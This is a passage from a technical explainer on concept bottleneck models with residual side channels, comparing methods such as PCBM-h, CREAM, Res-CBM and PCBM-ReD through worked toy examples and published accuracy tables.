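When only the residual can change, the concept loss is a constant and the penalty amounts to changing the training labels. To see this, take p̄ to be the PCBM's own probabilities and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p̄ log(p̄/p), a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Up to a constant and an overall factor, the loss is then the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the label y replaced by

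(y + βp̄) / (1 + β).

The residual therefore learns to predict a blend of the correct answer and the PCBM's answer. The concept branch assigns input B, the table without a dog, a 38% probability of being a table. With β = 1, the residual's target for this input is (1 + 0.38)/2 = 69%. With β = 5, the target is 48%, so even a residual that fit every target exactly would no longer correct the mistake.

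In general, with two classes, the target favours the correct class only if

β < 1 / (1 − 2p̄),

where p̄ is the probability, below 50%, that the concept branch gives to the correct class. The limit is about 4 for B. It is 1.02 for an image on which the concept branch is 99% confident in the wrong answer. As β increases, the residual first loses the ability to correct the concept branch's most confident mistakes.

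### Switching the residual off during training

Kalampalikis and colleagues control the side channel of their model, CREAM, by switching the whole channel off at random during training, with probability p. The rest of the model then has to predict from the concepts. Like a PCBM-h, CREAM uses a frozen backbone, but it learns its concepts and its final layer together with the side channel. The final model had these accuracies:

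| Task | Concepts | Black box | CREAM without side channel | CREAM with side channel | Concepts' importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing, incomplete concepts | 8 | 92.7% | 57.1% | 92.4% | 80% |
| Clothing, with seasons added | 11 | 92.7% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 94% |
| Birds | 112 | 74.9% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 96% |
| Smiling | 7 | 78.5% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 92% |

The last column is the concepts' Shapley importance. In the first row, the side channel raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, while the concepts still accounted for most of the importance.

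Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend p ≈ 0.8 as a starting point. They tested this on bird data by removing groups of related concepts. With p = 0.8, the concepts' importance stayed above 50% even when only about a tenth of the concepts remained. With p = 0.1, it fell below 50% once about 40% of them had been removed. Models with a higher p also gained more from corrections.

Dropout has much less to offer when the concept weights are fixed. Whenever training switches off the residual of a PCBM-h, the model is just the PCBM, and its loss doesn't depend on the residual weights. The average training loss is

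(1 − p) · (loss of the hybrid) + p · (loss of the PCBM),

and the second term is constant. Without an L2 penalty, the best residual is therefore the same for every p below 1, provided that training doesn't rescale the residual's output. With the penalty, dropout has the same effect on the best residual as raising the penalty's strength from 0.01 to 0.01/(1 − p), which is 0.05 for p = 0.8. Dropout can also slow the residual's learning, but longer training would undo that.

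This may also explain why CREAM kept its black-box accuracy on the incomplete clothing task even with p close to 1. Kalampalikis and colleagues themselves suggest that dropout slows the side channel's learning.

Debot and Marra compared dropout with their own penalty on CelebA, using a model that applies a neural network to the concepts and the side channel. Dropout made predictions more independent of the side channel, but only until accuracy began to fall. Their penalty increased independence further. However, they judged the methods by how often predictions stay the same without the side channel, which is almost what the penalty trains the model to do, and they tried more settings of the penalty than of the dropout rate.

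They also tested a method called "detach", which trains the concept part to predict the class by itself and trains the side channel to improve the combined prediction. Detach increased independence only slightly. A PCBM-h learns in a similar way, so fitting the concepts first may do little to limit the residual, although this test used a nonlinear concept part.

### Keeping the residual outside the concept span

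Another option is to restrict which directions the residual can use. If the rows of C are linearly independent concept vectors, the matrix

P = Cᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹C

projects any embedding onto the concept span. You can then train the residual on (I − P)f(x), the part of the embedding that is perpendicular to every concept vector. The residual can't add weight to any concept's direction, so the displayed concept weights are also the effective ones.

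In the toy model, this restriction changes the residual weights from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0, 0, 0.9), if retraining leaves the weight on wood grain as it was. The logits are then:

| Input | Restricted hybrid | After pruning "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, table with a dog | 2.25 | 1.45 |
| B, table without a dog | −0.41 | 0.39 |
| C, side view without a dog | 0.42 | 0.82 |

Pruning "dog" now fixes B, which the ordinary hybrid still got wrong after the same edit. Deleting the "dog" direction from the residual would also have fixed B, but the restriction removes the direction of every concept in the bank in advance. It also helps with corrections to single inputs. For input D, the table under a cloth, raising the flat-top score from 0.2 to 1.0 adds 0.8 to the logit, as much as changing the embedding itself.

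However, this restriction prevents the residual from correcting badly fitted concept weights. If many photographs like B were added to the training set, an ordinary residual could learn a weight of −0.8 on "dog" and cancel the false association. The restricted residual can only use wood grain, which is 0.1 for B, so it needs a weight above 5 to make the logit positive. With a weight of 5, a wooden chair with the embedding (−0.5, 0, 0.5) would get a logit of 2 and an 88% probability of being a table. The restricted residual also can't restore useful concepts that the elastic-net penalty removed.

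A larger concept bank leaves fewer dimensions for the residual. In the 1,024-dimensional CLIP embedding, 170 linearly independent concepts leave 854 dimensions, 527 leave 497 and 822 leave 202. *VLG-CBM* (2024) bounds the error of a classifier that uses random concept vectors. The bound depends on the part of the original classifier's weights outside the span of those vectors. On average, the squared length of this part is proportional to the number of dimensions left over.

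With 1,024 independent concepts, the restricted residual can contribute only its constants. The concept branch could then represent any linear probe, but if the elastic-net penalty makes it less accurate than the probe, the restricted residual can't recover the lost accuracy.

Restricting the residual doesn't necessarily make it small, either. Its contribution to C rises from 0.49 to 0.72, because the removed "dog" term had been cancelling part of the wood-grain term. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) tries to separate the information in the residual from the concepts, but Debot and Marra argue that a model can still depend heavily on a side channel that carries only information unrelated to the concepts.

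The perpendicular part of the embedding can also contain information about the concepts. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) divides a language model's representations in the same way, into a concept subspace and the part perpendicular to it, and measures how much information about the concept remains in the perpendicular part. For a PCBM-h, you could train a classifier to detect dogs from (I − P)f(x). If it succeeds, the residual can detect dogs too.

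To remove this overlap, you could predict each embedding from its concept scores with a linear regression and give the residual only the prediction error. The error is uncorrelated with every score on the training images. However, subtracting the prediction makes the residual depend on the scores again. If wood grain rises by 0.5 for each unit of flat top, the residual's wood-grain term becomes

0.9 × (wood grain − 0.5 × flat top),

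which changes the effective weight of "flat top" by −0.45. You can usually have accurate concept weights or an uncorrelated residual, but not both.

Marcou and colleagues warn against making the residual independent of the concepts in their own model, because it uses correlations between the residual and the concepts to update the residual after a correction. A PCBM-h doesn't make this update, so their reason doesn't apply to it.

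### Learning the missing concepts

*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a residual only as a temporary step. Its model, Res-CBM, first learns a small number of unnamed vectors that make up for what the concept bank lacks, then replaces them one by one with vectors that resemble named concepts.

If the rows of U are the unnamed vectors, the residual's output is

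r(f(x)) = VUf(x),

where V holds their class weights. For each batch of images, training makes two updates. It first adjusts the concept weights using the concepts alone, then holds them fixed while it adjusts U and V. The unnamed vectors therefore learn mainly from the concept branch's errors, as in a PCBM-h, but the concept weights keep changing throughout training.

Limiting the number of vectors limits how complex the residual can be. On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM used 15 vectors, so its residual could respond to at most 15 directions in the embedding space, compared with up to 100 for a PCBM-h residual, one for each class. On CIFAR-10, it used ten vectors for ten classes, which does not restrict the residual.

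To name the vectors, Shang and colleagues assemble candidate concepts from nouns and adjectives that describe the contents of photographs. They remove one unnamed vector and add a new one that starts near the average concept vector. Training adjusts the new vector to improve classification and increase its similarity to the five closest candidates. They repeat this until no unnamed vectors remain. In one example, the model confused honeybees with dragonflies until the method added the concept "nectar".

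Shang and colleagues compared the result with other models on the same CLIP backbone:

| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 88.6% | none | 70.0% | none |
| PCBM | 80.4% | 175 | 53.8% | 440 |
| PCBM-h | 87.6% | 175 | 66.8% | 440 |
| Res-CBM | 88.0% | 247 | 67.9% | 387 |

Res-CBM, which does not keep a residual, was slightly more accurate than the PCBM-h on both datasets. But the two models started from different concept banks and scaled their scores differently, so the discovered concepts may not explain the whole gain in accuracy.

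Comparing accuracy before and after the discovery step isolates its effect better. Across five image datasets with labelled attributes and the CUB birds dataset, discovery raised average accuracy from 58% to 70%, while a linear probe reached 77%. On CUB alone, discovery raised accuracy only from 59.9% to 62.4%, while the probe reached 72.1%. Shang and colleagues say that common words do not easily capture the subtle differences between such classes, and that specialised candidate concepts could help.

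They also propose a measure called Concept Utilization Efficiency,

CUE = 10,000 × accuracy / (number of concepts × average letters per concept),

which rewards models that classify well with few, short concepts. On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM scored 2.54 and the PCBM 1.36. On CIFAR-10, the PCBM scored slightly higher, 5.11 against 5.09, although it was 7.6 points less accurate.

CUE doesn't test whether a concept vector measures what its name describes. Replacing the name "automobile" with "car" would improve the score without changing the model. The name "nectar" needs particular scrutiny because its vector is learned, with training pulling it toward candidate concepts, and it may also respond to flowers or bees. Replacing the learned vector with CLIP's text embedding of "nectar" and measuring accuracy again would show how much the prediction depends on the difference between the two.

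With this method, you could keep a PCBM's existing weights fixed and learn weights only for the discovered concepts. The new concepts would then act as a small residual with named directions, which users could correct and prune like any other concept. But they couldn't do much to compensate for errors in the existing weights unless their vectors overlapped with those of the existing concepts.

### Rebuilding the embedding from concepts

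Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, try to make a residual unnecessary from the start. Their model, PCBM-ReD, looks for concepts that can reconstruct the backbone's embeddings:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding with a small number of active features, finds recurring patterns in the embeddings.
2. An AI model describes the images that activate each feature most strongly. A language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts, then rates them for relevance and visibility.
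3. A selection procedure adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that most improves the reconstruction of the embeddings. It rejects any concept whose vector is a combination of those already chosen.
4. For each image, the model writes the embedding as f(x) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + ε, where the c's are concept vectors and the w's are the new concept scores. It discards the remainder ε and classifies the image from the rest.

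Discarding ε prevents information from bypassing the concept scores. With the type of CLIP backbone used in the original PCBM experiments, PCBM-ReD reached 70.03% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.10% for a linear probe. The best PCBM-h reported by Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached 69.1% on the same dataset. Across 11 datasets with a larger backbone, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0%, compared with 87.4% for the linear probe and 83.4% for Res-CBM.

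The number of concepts weakens this result as evidence of interpretability. Gong and colleagues describe the decomposition as sparse, but they search for the best number of nonzero scores per image starting from 650. The larger backbone's shared image-text space has 768 dimensions, so the model can have at most 768 independent concepts. An image that uses 650 of them uses about 85% or more of the bank. If the model used all 768, ε would be zero for every image and the model would be a linear probe in different coordinates.

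The reconstructions seem almost complete. Gong and colleagues also classified images without any training, by comparing each embedding with CLIP's text embeddings of the class names. Replacing the original embeddings with the reconstructed ones changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on all 11 datasets. This shows that the concepts preserve the information in the embedding, but Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that enough random vectors can do the same.

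Overlapping concept vectors make these scores unstable, just as they made the effective weights unstable. With the same vectors for brown hair, (1, 0), and black hair, (0.98, 0.2), the only exact decomposition of the embedding (0.5, 0.2) gives black hair a score of 1 and brown hair a score of −0.48. If the second entry of the embedding rises to 0.3, the scores become 1.5 and −0.97. This small change roughly doubles the negative score for brown hair, even though the embedding's component along the brown hair vector is still 0.5.

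Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations that listed the top three concepts for correctly classified images. The volunteers generally rated PCBM-ReD's explanations above those of LaBo, which gets its concepts from a language model, except on food images. The ratings show that the listed concepts often suit the image, but not how much they contributed to the prediction compared with the hundreds of concepts not listed. The published examples include some poor matches, such as "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" for a Tibetan terrier.

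A model with a small residual can be easier to understand than one with more concepts. Wang and colleagues asked 57 people to rate how easy different models were to understand. They rated a PIE model with six readable features and a black box that supplied 10% of the prediction higher than a linear model with 14 features. When the black box supplied 40%, the ratings fell, and some people found the model vague and less trustworthy.

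Smaller versions of PCBM-ReD offer better evidence that its concepts are useful. On average across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset, accuracy was reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly stopped improving at 300. Gong and colleagues' selection procedure also beat random selection most clearly when the concept bank was small. Fifty vectors can't completely reconstruct a typical embedding, so the choice of vectors matters more. Comparing the 50 concepts with 50 random directions would show how much of the accuracy depends on the concepts themselves.
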